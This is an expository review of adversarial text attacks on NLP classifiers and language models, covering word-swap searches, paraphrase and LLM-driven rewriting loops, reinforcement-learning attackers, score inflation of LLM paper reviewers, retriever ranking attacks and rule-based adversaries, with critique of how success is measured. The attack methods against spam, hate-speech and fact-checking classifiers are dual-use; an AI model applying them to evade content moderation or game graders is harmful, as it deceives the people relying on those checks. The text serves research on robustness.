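If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/50, the text's perplexity is 50. Clumsy word swaps raise the perplexity. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) altered questions about financial documents to make language models answer them wrongly. In attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, questions altered by gradient-guided word swaps had an average perplexity of 400, compared with about 71 for questions rewritten by a language model.

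Perplexity doesn't measure faithfulness to the original, so "a winter's day" easily passes a perplexity check. It can also penalise correct sentences that contain rare words or names.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, first tried to measure fluency with a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable English, but it rated word salad as very acceptable. They had more success using the probability that another language model, XLNet, gave to the whole sentence, adjusted for length. Changes in this score agreed well with human ratings of fluency for the three attacks they checked.

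### Overlap

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Like an image norm, it is exact and easy to compute. It suits attacks that misspell words. Some defences come with a proof that no change within a given edit distance can alter the model's answer.

Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning when whole words are replaced. Turning "summer" into "winter" takes only four substitutions, but turning "why" into its old synonym "wherefore" takes seven edits. Word-swapping attacks therefore usually limit the share of changed words instead, though this is also a poor guide to whether a sentence keeps its meaning.

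BLEU, a machine translation score that counts shared words and phrases, isn't much better. In Xu and colleagues' tests on short Yelp reviews, HotFlip's texts scored between 80 and 93 out of 100, but people mostly judged them to be poor paraphrases.

### Whether a reader would suspect anything

Morris and colleagues showed people a shuffled mix of original and attacked film-review sentences and asked which ones a computer had altered. If the edits were unnoticeable, people would be right half the time. For TextFooler, they were right 69.2% of the time, marking 57% of the attacked sentences and 19% of the originals as altered.

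A classifier trained to separate real from altered text could replace the human judges, but it would learn the patterns of particular attacks and might miss those of a new one. Whether a phrase looks suspicious also depends on the setting. One that seems normal in a child's homework may stand out in an academic paper. With illegally shared documents, as with illegal streams, it may not matter whether the changes look suspicious.

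### Setting the thresholds by human judgement

Morris and colleagues also asked online workers to rate whether each attack's changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples per combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below the 4 ("agree") they required. TextFooler targeted BERT and the genetic attack targeted a recurrent network, so the gap may not come from the attacks alone.

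The team then looked for thresholds that people would accept. Workers rated pairs of words without context, and the team used their ratings to choose a minimum word cosine similarity of 0.9. With this minimum, the team generated examples at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and found that people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved at 0.98. The 0.98 threshold applies to the team's BERT-based sentence encoder, which differs from the one in the original TextFooler, so it can't simply be reused with another encoder.

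They added both thresholds and LanguageTool to TextFooler's search and attacked BERT again. They also removed each of the three checks in turn. The table gives success rates in per cent. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Version of the attack | IMDB | Yelp | Film-review sentences | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
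| All three strict checks | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 |
| Without the sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Without the grammar checker | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

The strict checks raised the rating for preserved meaning from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB and from 3.37 to 4.18 on film-review sentences. On Yelp it rose from 3.05 to 3.94, just short of the target. The checks also lowered people's accuracy at spotting the altered film-review sentences from 69.2% to 58.8%.

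The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on IMDB slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applied. This is probably because IMDB reviews are more than 200 words long, so replacing a few words barely changes the vector for the whole review. The same sentence threshold was more restrictive on film-review sentences, which average 20 words. SNLI's sentences are even shorter and were easy to attack, but replacing a single word in them can change the correct answer.

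Removing the grammar checker made almost no difference. The other two checks may have already removed most of the ungrammatical swaps. The grammar checker also worked poorly on the film-review sentences, which are all in lower case.

Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because strict thresholds also reject good swaps. The attack failed under the strict settings on a review containing the phrase "a passable date film", while the original TextFooler had fooled BERT by changing "passable" to "presentable". Readers could reasonably disagree about whether that swap keeps the meaning.

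The stricter examples were slightly better for training. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from the film-review training set, and the strict version produced only 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding the strict ones raised it a little. Neither set significantly changed BERT's robustness against the two attacks.

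### Comparing searches under equal constraints

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues tested whether the search or the constraints explained this difference by running both searches on 1,000 film-review sentences with the same constraints.

| Constraints | Search | Success (%) | Words changed (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
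| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1 | 18.9 | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0 | 17.2 | 3,226 |
| Strict | Greedy | 10.6 | 11.1 | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0 | 11.0 | 4,432 |

The genetic search did slightly better both times, so TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser constraints. Under the strict constraints, the genetic search's success rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, but it used more than 160 times as many queries. Changing the constraints shifted the success rate by about 80 points, far more than changing the search did.

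### How people see nine attacks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, used nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and showed 378 people original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. People judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals. These figures are close to the 57% and 19% from Morris and colleagues' much smaller test.

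People also gave 71.9% of the altered texts their original label, positive or negative, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered texts. The attacks therefore seem to have changed the label people chose for about one text in six. The table shows six of the nine attacks. The last column gives the average rating, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes), of whether the altered text preserved the original's meaning.

| Attack | Original label kept (%) | Judged computer-altered (%) | Grammar errors added (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
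|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 16.4 | 1.70 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 29.0 | 1.70 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5 | 68.5 | 39.1 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 55.4 | 2.07 |
| Fast genetic attack | 84.2 | 46.5 | 34.5 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 2.47 |

CLARE and BAE, like BERT-Attack, take their candidates from a masked language model. CLARE and BAE added the fewest grammar errors, and their texts raised less suspicion than most, but people gave these texts the original label barely more often than chance. People gave TextFooler's texts the original label much more often, although its synonyms added many more grammar errors. An attack that checks only fluency or only similarity can therefore do well on that measure and fail on the other.

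The sampling affects some of these numbers. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with a wide range of changes, up to 40% of the words, so heavily altered texts may be more common in the survey than in an attack's normal output. The fast genetic attack never changed more than 20% of the words, which may partly explain why people found its texts less suspicious.

A text that passes a grammar checker may still look wrong to readers. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people thought the attack had added errors to 40.6%.

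One of the survey's other findings about grammar is probably a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors (44.6% judged computer-altered) than of texts without them (73.0%). But participants were asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis took "yes" to mean that there were errors, the two figures are swapped, and people were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect. The same mistake would explain why people seemed to find fewer errors in heavily altered texts while LanguageTool found more.

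### Why TextFooler's own ratings were better

Jin and colleagues had also asked people to judge TextFooler's output, with much better results. Two judges rated its film-review sentences 4.01 out of 5 for grammar, close to the 4.22 for the originals. Similarity in meaning averaged 0.91, where "similar" counts as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0.

The wording of the questions explains much of the gap. Jin and colleagues asked whether the two sentences were similar, while Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten of the full sentence's 13 words are the same, so a judge might well call the two versions similar, but hardly anyone would agree that the changes preserve the meaning. For grammar, Jin and colleagues had each sentence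 rated on its own, so a clumsy original could make a clumsy altered version look normal. Asking whether the attack *added* errors avoids this problem. The studies also differed in their victim models and number of judges, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

The studies agree much more closely on whether altered texts keep their labels. In Jin and colleagues' test, people gave the original and altered film-review sentences the same label 92% of the time. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people labelled TextFooler's texts correctly almost as often as unaltered ones. In *AdvExpander*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) found a small drop on IMDB, from 88% to 84%. When the task was to decide whether two questions mean the same, the drop was larger, from 85% to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

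TextFooler thus often changes what a review says without changing whether it is favourable. An adversarial example only needs the correct answer to stay the same, so requiring a rating of 4 for meaning is stricter than necessary for sentiment classification. The share of film-review sentences on which TextFooler can validly fool BERT is probably well above 10.6%, though below 86.6%. For tasks that depend on exact meaning, such as matching questions, a figure based on the stricter test is probably more accurate.

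### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so recent work often uses a language model instead. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a model scores the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 10, and the attack requires a minimum score. A higher minimum keeps the text closer to the original but lowers the success rate, just as a higher cosine threshold does. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to choose the better of two attacked texts for naturalness, meaning and grammar, and randomises their order because models can favour a text for its position.

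Language models used as judges agree fairly well with people about meaning. Sharma and colleagues count two questions as equivalent only if each implies the other, and use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge this. They compared its decisions with those of two people on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other.

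The judge's errors matter more than the average, though, because an attack tries many candidates and keeps any that the judge accepts. *SECA* (2025) compared a similar judge with two people. The judge accepted every pair that either person considered equivalent, but one person rejected 23% of the pairs it accepted and the other rejected 32%. A judge whose only errors are accepting pairs it should reject inflates the attack's success rate.

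Sharma and colleagues' examples seem to have the same problem. One successful attack replaced "total number of shares" in a question with "total number per share", which changed the question's meaning.

Fluency is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about it. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), two people chose the better of two attacked texts. They agreed 75% of the time on meaning but only 63% on naturalness, where chance agreement would be 50%. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human consensus on the fluency of 100 generated texts 73% of the time, while two people matched each other 66% of the time. The model's result may be inflated because the people saw its score and said whether they agreed with it.

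Judges also use the same scale very differently. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), people gave 88% of a set of summaries the top score for fluency. Mistral gave it to 37%, Llama 3.1 to 9% and Gemini Flash to 1%. Adding four rated examples to Gemini Flash's instructions raised its share to 68%. A rule such as "accept texts that score at least 4" is therefore unreliable until someone has compared that judge's scores, under the same instructions, with people's scores.

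Most of the fluency comparisons used ordinary generated text, not text from an attack that had searched for errors the judge misses. Some researchers still use human raters as well. The paper on the label-only attack LBA cites evidence that GPT-4o's ratings correlate well with human ones, but also includes a human check of 50 examples per attack on each of two datasets.

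## Paraphrases and rewrites by language models

A word-level attack keeps the sentence's structure, so it can check each swap separately. A paraphrase may reorder the clauses and replace most of the words, so someone has to judge whether the sentence as a whole still has the same correct answer.

### Steering a paraphrase by its grammar

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, built a network that paraphrases a sentence into a given grammatical structure. They trained it on more than 50 million sentence pairs, made by machine-translating the Czech half of a Czech-English collection into English and pairing each translation with the original English sentence. A parser labelled the structure of each sentence, and the network learned to produce the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the second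 one's structure.

Writing out a full parse tree is tedious, so the attacker supplies only its top two levels, called a template. For "She drove home", the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Another network fills in the rest of the tree. Some templates don't suit the sentence. For example, one turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into a question about getting a good burglar. Filters remove some of these failures, but people still judged that 18% of a sample of filtered outputs were not paraphrases at all, about the same as for ordinary back-translation.

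The attack paraphrases each sentence using ten random templates, without using the victim model's answers to guide the search. It succeeds if any paraphrase turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Against a recurrent network, it succeeded on 41.8% of film-review sentences and 33.8% of sentence pairs from SICK, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Ten back-translations of each sentence succeeded on only 20.2% and 20.4%, respectively. In one case, the network misclassified the sentiment of "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" after the paraphrase moved "in watching the child suffer" to the front.

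When crowd workers labelled 100 successful paraphrases from each task, their labels matched the original ones 77% and 78% of the time, so more than a fifth of the successes are doubtful. Adding paraphrases to the training data cut the success rates to 31.4% and 19.8% with almost no change in ordinary accuracy, but Iyyer and colleagues tested this only with templates from the same set.

### Changing the style

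Style-transfer attacks change a text's style but keep its content, for example by rewriting a plain sentence as verse. The best known is StyleAdv, which Fanchao Qi and co-authors published in 2021. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) explains that such attacks rely on style being irrelevant to many tasks, so changing it shouldn't change the correct answer.

A style-transfer model may change a sentence's content as well as its style. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may have changed the true labels of some sentences in a related attack, which uses style as a hidden trigger planted during training.

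### Language models in a loop

In newer attacks, a general language model writes the paraphrase and revises it using the victim's answers. *From Insight to Exploit*, published in November 2025, uses one model to explain why the victim gave its correct answer, turn the explanation into instructions for a rewrite, and write the rewrite. The same model scores how similar the new text is to the original, from 1 to 10. If the victim still answers correctly or the similarity is too low, the result is used to write the next round of instructions. The attack needs only the victim's label and stops after at most eight rounds.

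The victims were GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which classified texts from instructions alone. Each of the four datasets below supplied 100 texts from the harmful class, and the attack used only those the victim had classified correctly. The same model served as attacker, judge and victim. The table gives success rates, the judge's average similarity score, and the average cosine similarity from a separate sentence encoder.

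| Dataset | GPT-4o: success (%) | Judge | Cosine | Llama 3: success (%) | Judge | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5 | 7.7 | 0.50 | 63.5 | 6.9 | 0.43 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8 | 8.6 | 0.52 | 98.9 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 7.6 | 0.46 | 86.0 | 7.7 | 0.27 |
| False political claims | 65.5 | 8.3 | 0.65 | 100.0 | 8.0 | 0.69 |

An older attack, which tells a language model to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase without feedback, never exceeded 1.2% on the same texts.

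Llama 3 looks easier to fool than GPT-4o in large part because the attacker and judge changed along with the victim. When GPT-4o wrote and judged the rewrites aimed at Llama 3, the success rates in the four rows fell to 53.1%, 93.1%, 53.0% and 60.9%. These are close to GPT-4o's own results except on toxic comments, where Llama 3 was harder to fool. The rates also vary between runs. A repeat with GPT-4o under the same similarity threshold gave 59.5% on false political claims instead of 65.5%.

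### When the rewrite changes the correct answer

Many of these successes probably aren't adversarial examples. For one offensive tweet, the generated instructions were to keep the meaning but remove "any hateful or offensive language". The original tweet rated a woman on a scale of 1 to 10 and called her by an insult, while the rewrite called her "this person". A classifier that labels the rewrite inoffensive may well be right.

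The false claims have a similar problem. One original statement said a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to the solar company Solyndra. The rewrite said he supported it, which is a different claim, so someone would have to check whether it is also false. In the spam messages, the attacker often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. *From Insight to Exploit* acknowledges these effects and points out that a spammer could put the details back. The classifier might then recognise the message as spam again.

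For tweets rewritten by Llama 3, the judge's average similarity score was 7.7 out of 10, while the average cosine similarity was 0.10. Cosine similarity is unreliable too, but a gap this large suggests that the judge accepted texts that kept little of the original. A simpler version of the attack, without the explanation step, often kept only fragments of the spam messages, and Llama 3 still scored these rewrites as highly similar to the originals.

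The transfer results also fit this reading. A separate hate-speech classifier labelled every successful tweet harmless. A good classifier should do that if the attack had removed the hate, but it would be remarkable if the tweets were still hateful.

Word-level attacks also often change the meaning of a sentence. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hou and co-authors in which 56.5% of attacks did so. This is harder to prevent in a free rewrite because there is no list of swaps to inspect. Automatic labelling is also difficult, as Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*. An adversarial example is by definition one that a model gets wrong, so a similar model can't be trusted to label it correctly.

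Generated examples can be useful for training even when their labels are doubtful. Sinha and colleagues trained a generator to imitate texts that people had written to fool a model, then added its output to a classifier's training data. The classifier's accuracy on two later rounds of human attacks rose from 32.5% to 43.4% and from 29.4% to 40.2%. Neither a high success rate nor a low rate of wrong labels reliably predicted which generator would help most. Synthetic attacks from methods that weren't trained on the human examples lowered robustness.

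### Rewriting claims for fact-checkers

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that search for evidence before judging a political claim true or false. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites, and a second copy revised the instructions after each failure. The attack was limited to ten attempts per claim and used only the system's verdict as feedback. Every rewrite had to pass two embedding-based similarity tests, a GPT-4o check that the core claim was unchanged, and a GPT-4o-mini fluency check.

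| Fact-checker | Language model | Accuracy before attack (%) | Attack success (%) | Success after simplifying the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | GPT-4o-mini | 82.4 | 40.3 | 20.8 |
| ICL | Qwen2-VL-72B | 71.2 | 30.4 | 10.6 |
| Perplexity | Sonar | 86.2 | 20.0 | 10.4 |

The victim systems were not strong. About 85% of the claims in the dataset are false, so always answering "false" would have beaten two of the three. An older system, ClaimBuster, failed on 97% of claims, but this figure counts "not enough information" as a wrong answer.

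TextFooler and three other word or character attacks succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the three newer fact-checkers. These attacks need the target's probabilities, which the fact-checkers didn't provide, so they ran on a surrogate model instead. The comparison therefore favours the rewrites, which could be tried on the real fact-checker. Bethany and colleagues try to separate the effect of rewriting from that of this access by testing a version of the rewriting attack that never revises its instructions. It still succeeded on 14.6% to 35.9% of claims, but it could also try its rewrites on the real fact-checker, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap comes from rewriting.

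The successful rewrites were longer and harder to read than the originals, and they often added hedges such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". A hedge can make a false claim true. For example, "the mayor reportedly raised taxes" is true if a newspaper once wrote that she had, even if she never did. The GPT-4o check should catch such cases, but GPT-4o also wrote the rewrites, and people didn't review the successful ones. Three people had rated 200 other pairs to set the similarity thresholds.

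The defence in the last column had GPT-4o rewrite each claim in plain language and remove ambiguous qualifiers. It roughly halved the success rate on two systems and cut it by almost two thirds on the third. Part of this reduction may come from GPT-4o restoring the original claim where a hedge had changed it.

### Rewriting lies and true stories

Rewording a text is less likely to change its correct label when that label depends on where the text came from. For example, an invented story is still invented after someone rewords it. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, attacked a classifier designed to distinguish true personal stories from invented ones. The classifier, based on ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, was 78% accurate. The experiment used only stories that it had classified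 correctly with at least 80% confidence. Llama 3.3 and human volunteers each had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt.

| Attacker | Invented story accepted as true (%) | True story rejected as invented (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6 | 4.2 |
| People | 52.7 | 52.2 |

Llama 3.3 seems to have made much the same changes whichever label it was told to make the classifier give, and these changes happened to make stories look true. A success rate measured in only one direction can therefore be misleading. *From Insight to Exploit* tested only the change from harmful to harmless.

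Separate raters judged whether each rewrite followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. They rated Llama 3.3's rewrites about as highly as the original stories and the human rewrites lower. Pfründer and colleagues excluded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites. These ratings are better evidence of validity than a similarity score, but a rewrite can fit a short summary and still contain invented details, which could make a true story partly false.

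### Training an attacker by reward

The attacks so far either ignore the victim's answers or feed them back as text. Reinforcement learning uses the answers to change the attacker's own parameters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, applied it to token swaps, not whole-sentence rewrites. Their attacker is a BERT model that proposes new tokens, and its reward for turning text $x$ into $x'$ is

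$$r = \alpha\,\big[C(y\mid x)-C(y\mid x')\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\text{sim}(x,x').$$

Here $C(y\mid x)$ is the victim's probability for the correct answer $y$, and sim is the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings. Training samples an edit for each of $b$ texts, queries the victim, and moves the attacker's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log A_\theta(x'_i\mid x_i),$$

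where $A_\theta(x'_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the attacker makes that edit. Edits with a high reward become more likely. The method needs the victim's probabilities but not its gradients.

The attacked models were BERT classifiers trained on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar set of sentence pairs. After training, the attack ranks tokens by the effect of deleting them, much as TextFooler does, then tries up to 40 replacements for each of the top three. MNLI's "matched" test pairs come from the same kinds of text as its training data, while the "mismatched" pairs come from different kinds.

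| Dataset | Accuracy after RL-ATTACK (%) | Same attacker, untrained (%) | TextFooler (%) | Similarity, RL-ATTACK | Similarity, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.9 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.8 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The attacker fooled BERT on nearly every text even without training, though training helped. The attack used 13 to 16 queries per text on average, not counting the queries used for training.

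Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in these experiments, which removes similarity from the reward. The similarity scores in the table are still higher than TextFooler's, probably because the attack changes fewer tokens. The attack also has no grammar check. One edit replaced the full stop after "people" with "g", producing "peopleg". This edit doesn't change the correct answer, but other swaps may.

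### Language models as graders

A grade has no single correct answer, so an attack's success is harder to define. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models score scientific papers on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity, in *Breaking the Reviewer*. They then altered passages that the model had repeated in its own review. They counted an attack as successful if the sum of the eight scores rose by at least one point. The table gives success rates in per cent on 523 machine-learning papers.

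| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 87 | 90 | 81 | 91 |
| PuncAttack (punctuation) | 85 | 87 | 77 | 87 |
| TextFooler (words) | 89 | 92 | 85 | 91 |
| BERT-Attack (words) | 87 | 89 | 71 | 90 |
| StyleAdv (style) | 89 | 92 | 82 | 92 |

The threshold is low. The average rise was between 2.4 and 4.7 points over all eight aspects, or about 0.3 to 0.6 points per aspect. Each attack also submitted 25 to 69 versions of a paper on average and searched for the highest-scoring one. If a model's scores vary a little from one run to the next, the best of 50 gradings will usually beat a single grading even when the paper hasn't changed. This could also explain why misplaced punctuation raised the scores almost as often as a change of style. A fair test would compare the attack's best score with the best score from grading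 the unaltered paper the same number of times.

### Pushing a document up the search results

Many language-model systems retrieve documents before they answer, so an attacker may target the retriever instead of the language model. In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked coCondenser, a retriever that turns queries and documents into vectors and returns the documents closest to the query. The attack appends a retrieved document on the query's topic to the attacker's document. It then replaces words with synonyms, using gradients from a surrogate retriever trained on coCondenser's search results.

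Wei and colleagues' attack moved 55.4% of documents originally ranked between 101 and 200 into the top ten, and 34.9% of those ranked below 1,000. For the lower-ranked group, appending text alone succeeded 4.5% of the time and synonym swaps alone 15.6%. A document that now contains a relevant passage may deserve a higher rank. The changes don't have to be imperceptible, so the attack is closer to search-engine spam than to an adversarial example in the usual sense.

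### How the tested models compare with current ones

GPT-4o, a victim model in two of these studies, dates from 2024. It and the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models are generations behind the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The attack success rates in these studies can't be carried over to the newer models.

Better models may not always be harder to fool. In the peer-review tests, all five attacks raised GPT-4o's scores more often than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Of the three newer fact-checkers, Perplexity was the most accurate and the hardest to fool, but Verifact was more accurate than ICL and easier to fool.

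*From Insight to Exploit* predicts that its attack will get stronger as language models improve. But when Pfründer's team compared three models as attackers, Llama 3.3 did better than the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.

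## Rule-based attacks on text

A rule is a fixed edit that applies to many inputs, such as replacing "movie" with "film" wherever it appears. Most of the text attacks described so far alter one text at a time, and a developer may read a hundred successful examples without seeing what they have in common. With a rule, the developer can judge whether the edit keeps the meaning, run it over a whole test set to see how many of the model's answers change, and then apply it to the training data and retrain the model. But a fixed edit can't adapt to each text, so it usually fools a model on fewer inputs than a search would.

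### From single paraphrases to rules

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) derive rules from individual paraphrases. They translate a sentence into French and Portuguese and back, which gives a list of possible paraphrases with a probability for each. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes the model's answer is a semantically equivalent adversary. Finding one requires access only to the model's answers.

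The probability $P(x'|x)$ of a paraphrase $x'$ is a poor measure of its quality, because it also depends on how many other good paraphrases the sentence has. If there are ten equally good ones, none can have a probability above 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that back-translation returns the original sentence:

$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(x'|x)}{P(x|x)}\right)$$

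If the original sentence has a probability of 0.02 and the paraphrase 0.01, the score is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1.

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if its score is at least 0.0008, a threshold the team set using ratings from crowd workers. This is a loose test, since a paraphrase can pass while being over 1,000 times less probable than the original sentence.

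The method next generalises individual edits into rules. Suppose changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" fools the model. The smallest edit that explains the change is "What → Which", but this would also turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" The method therefore also proposes narrower rules that include the neighbouring word, such as "What color → Which color", or its part of speech, such as "What NOUN → Which NOUN". It then discards any rule for which fewer than 90% of the edited sentences count as equivalent to the originals, which removes "What → Which".

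### Choosing a small set

Many of the remaining rules overlap, and nobody wants to read them all. Ribeiro and colleagues look for a set $R$ of at most $B$ rules that maximises

$$\sum_{x} \max_{r\in R}\; S(x,r(x))\cdot \text{SEA}(x,r(x)),$$

where $r(x)$ is the edited sentence and SEA is 1 if it is a semantically equivalent adversary and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, each sentence counts only once, however many rules fool the model on it.

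This invented example has three rules and four questions. Each entry is the similarity score if the rule changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What NOUN → Which NOUN | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.3 |
| What color → Which color | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| color → colour | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

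If two rules can be chosen, a greedy search first picks "What NOUN → Which NOUN", which has the highest total. "What color → Which color" would then add nothing, because the first rule already makes the same edits. "color → colour" would add 0.7 from question 4 but nothing from question 2, where its 0.5 is below the 0.8 that question already has. The search therefore picks "color → colour" second, although it has the lowest total of the three rules.

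Greedy search can miss the best set of rules. Suppose one rule fools the model on questions 1 to 4, another on 1, 2 and 5, and a third on 3, 4 and 6, all with a score of 1. Greedy search takes the first rule and then one of the others, which covers five questions. The second and third rules together cover all six.

The shortfall is limited because a rule never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. Each greedy choice therefore closes at least $1/B$ of the remaining gap to the best possible total. After $B$ choices, the gap is at most $(1-1/B)^B$ of that total. This fraction is always less than $1/e$, so greedy search achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best total. For two rules the guarantee is 75%, and the example above reaches 83%.

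### Experts against automatic rules

Some of the rules found this way look trivial. Doubling the question mark changed 3% of a reading-comprehension model's correct answers. On a visual question-answering model, replacing "What NOUN" with "Which NOUN" changed 3.9%, and replacing "color" with "colour" changed 2.2%. None of that model's training questions began with "Which".

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules for each of two tasks. The experts could immediately see how many mistakes each rule caused. They then reviewed 20 automatically generated rules per task, and the comparison used the first ten they accepted.

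| | Questions about pictures | Film-review sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers changed by experts' own rules (%) | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers changed by accepted automatic rules (%) | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing automatic rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Automatic rules accepted, out of 20 | 8.7 | 17.3 |

The rules the experts accepted were far more damaging than the ones they wrote themselves, and took less of their time. But on the picture task, the experts rejected more than half of the rules, even though all of them had passed the 90% filter. The rejected rules included changing "on" to "in" and "are" to "is". The method is good at suggesting rules for a person to check, but without that review, its results would overstate how often the model fails.

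People were better at finding single examples than at finding rules. When crowd workers had ten attempts at each question about a picture, they produced a valid adversary in 34% of comparisons, while the automatic method did so in 36%. When workers chose from the method's top five suggestions, its rate rose to 45%. The workers' own paraphrases also changed sentence structure much more than back-translation, which rarely changes it.

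To fix the faults, the team applied the most widely accepted rules to the training data and retrained both models. The picture model's error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% on correctly answered test questions edited with the same rules, but rose from 44.4% to 45.7% on ordinary questions. The sentiment model's error rate fell from 12.6% to 3.4% on correctly classified text edited with the rules, and from 22.1% to 21.3% on ordinary text. Because the rules were the same in training and testing, these results don't show whether the models handle other rewordings better.

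### Distractor sentences

An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that they did. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Their attack adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembles the question but is about something else. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

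1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list with one entry for each of 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Use one of about 50 handwritten grammar rules to combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
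4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and remove sentences that conflict with the true answer.

This produces up to five approved sentences per question. The main attack, AddSent, tries each one on the model and keeps the most damaging. A second version, AddOneSent, picks one at random without querying the model.

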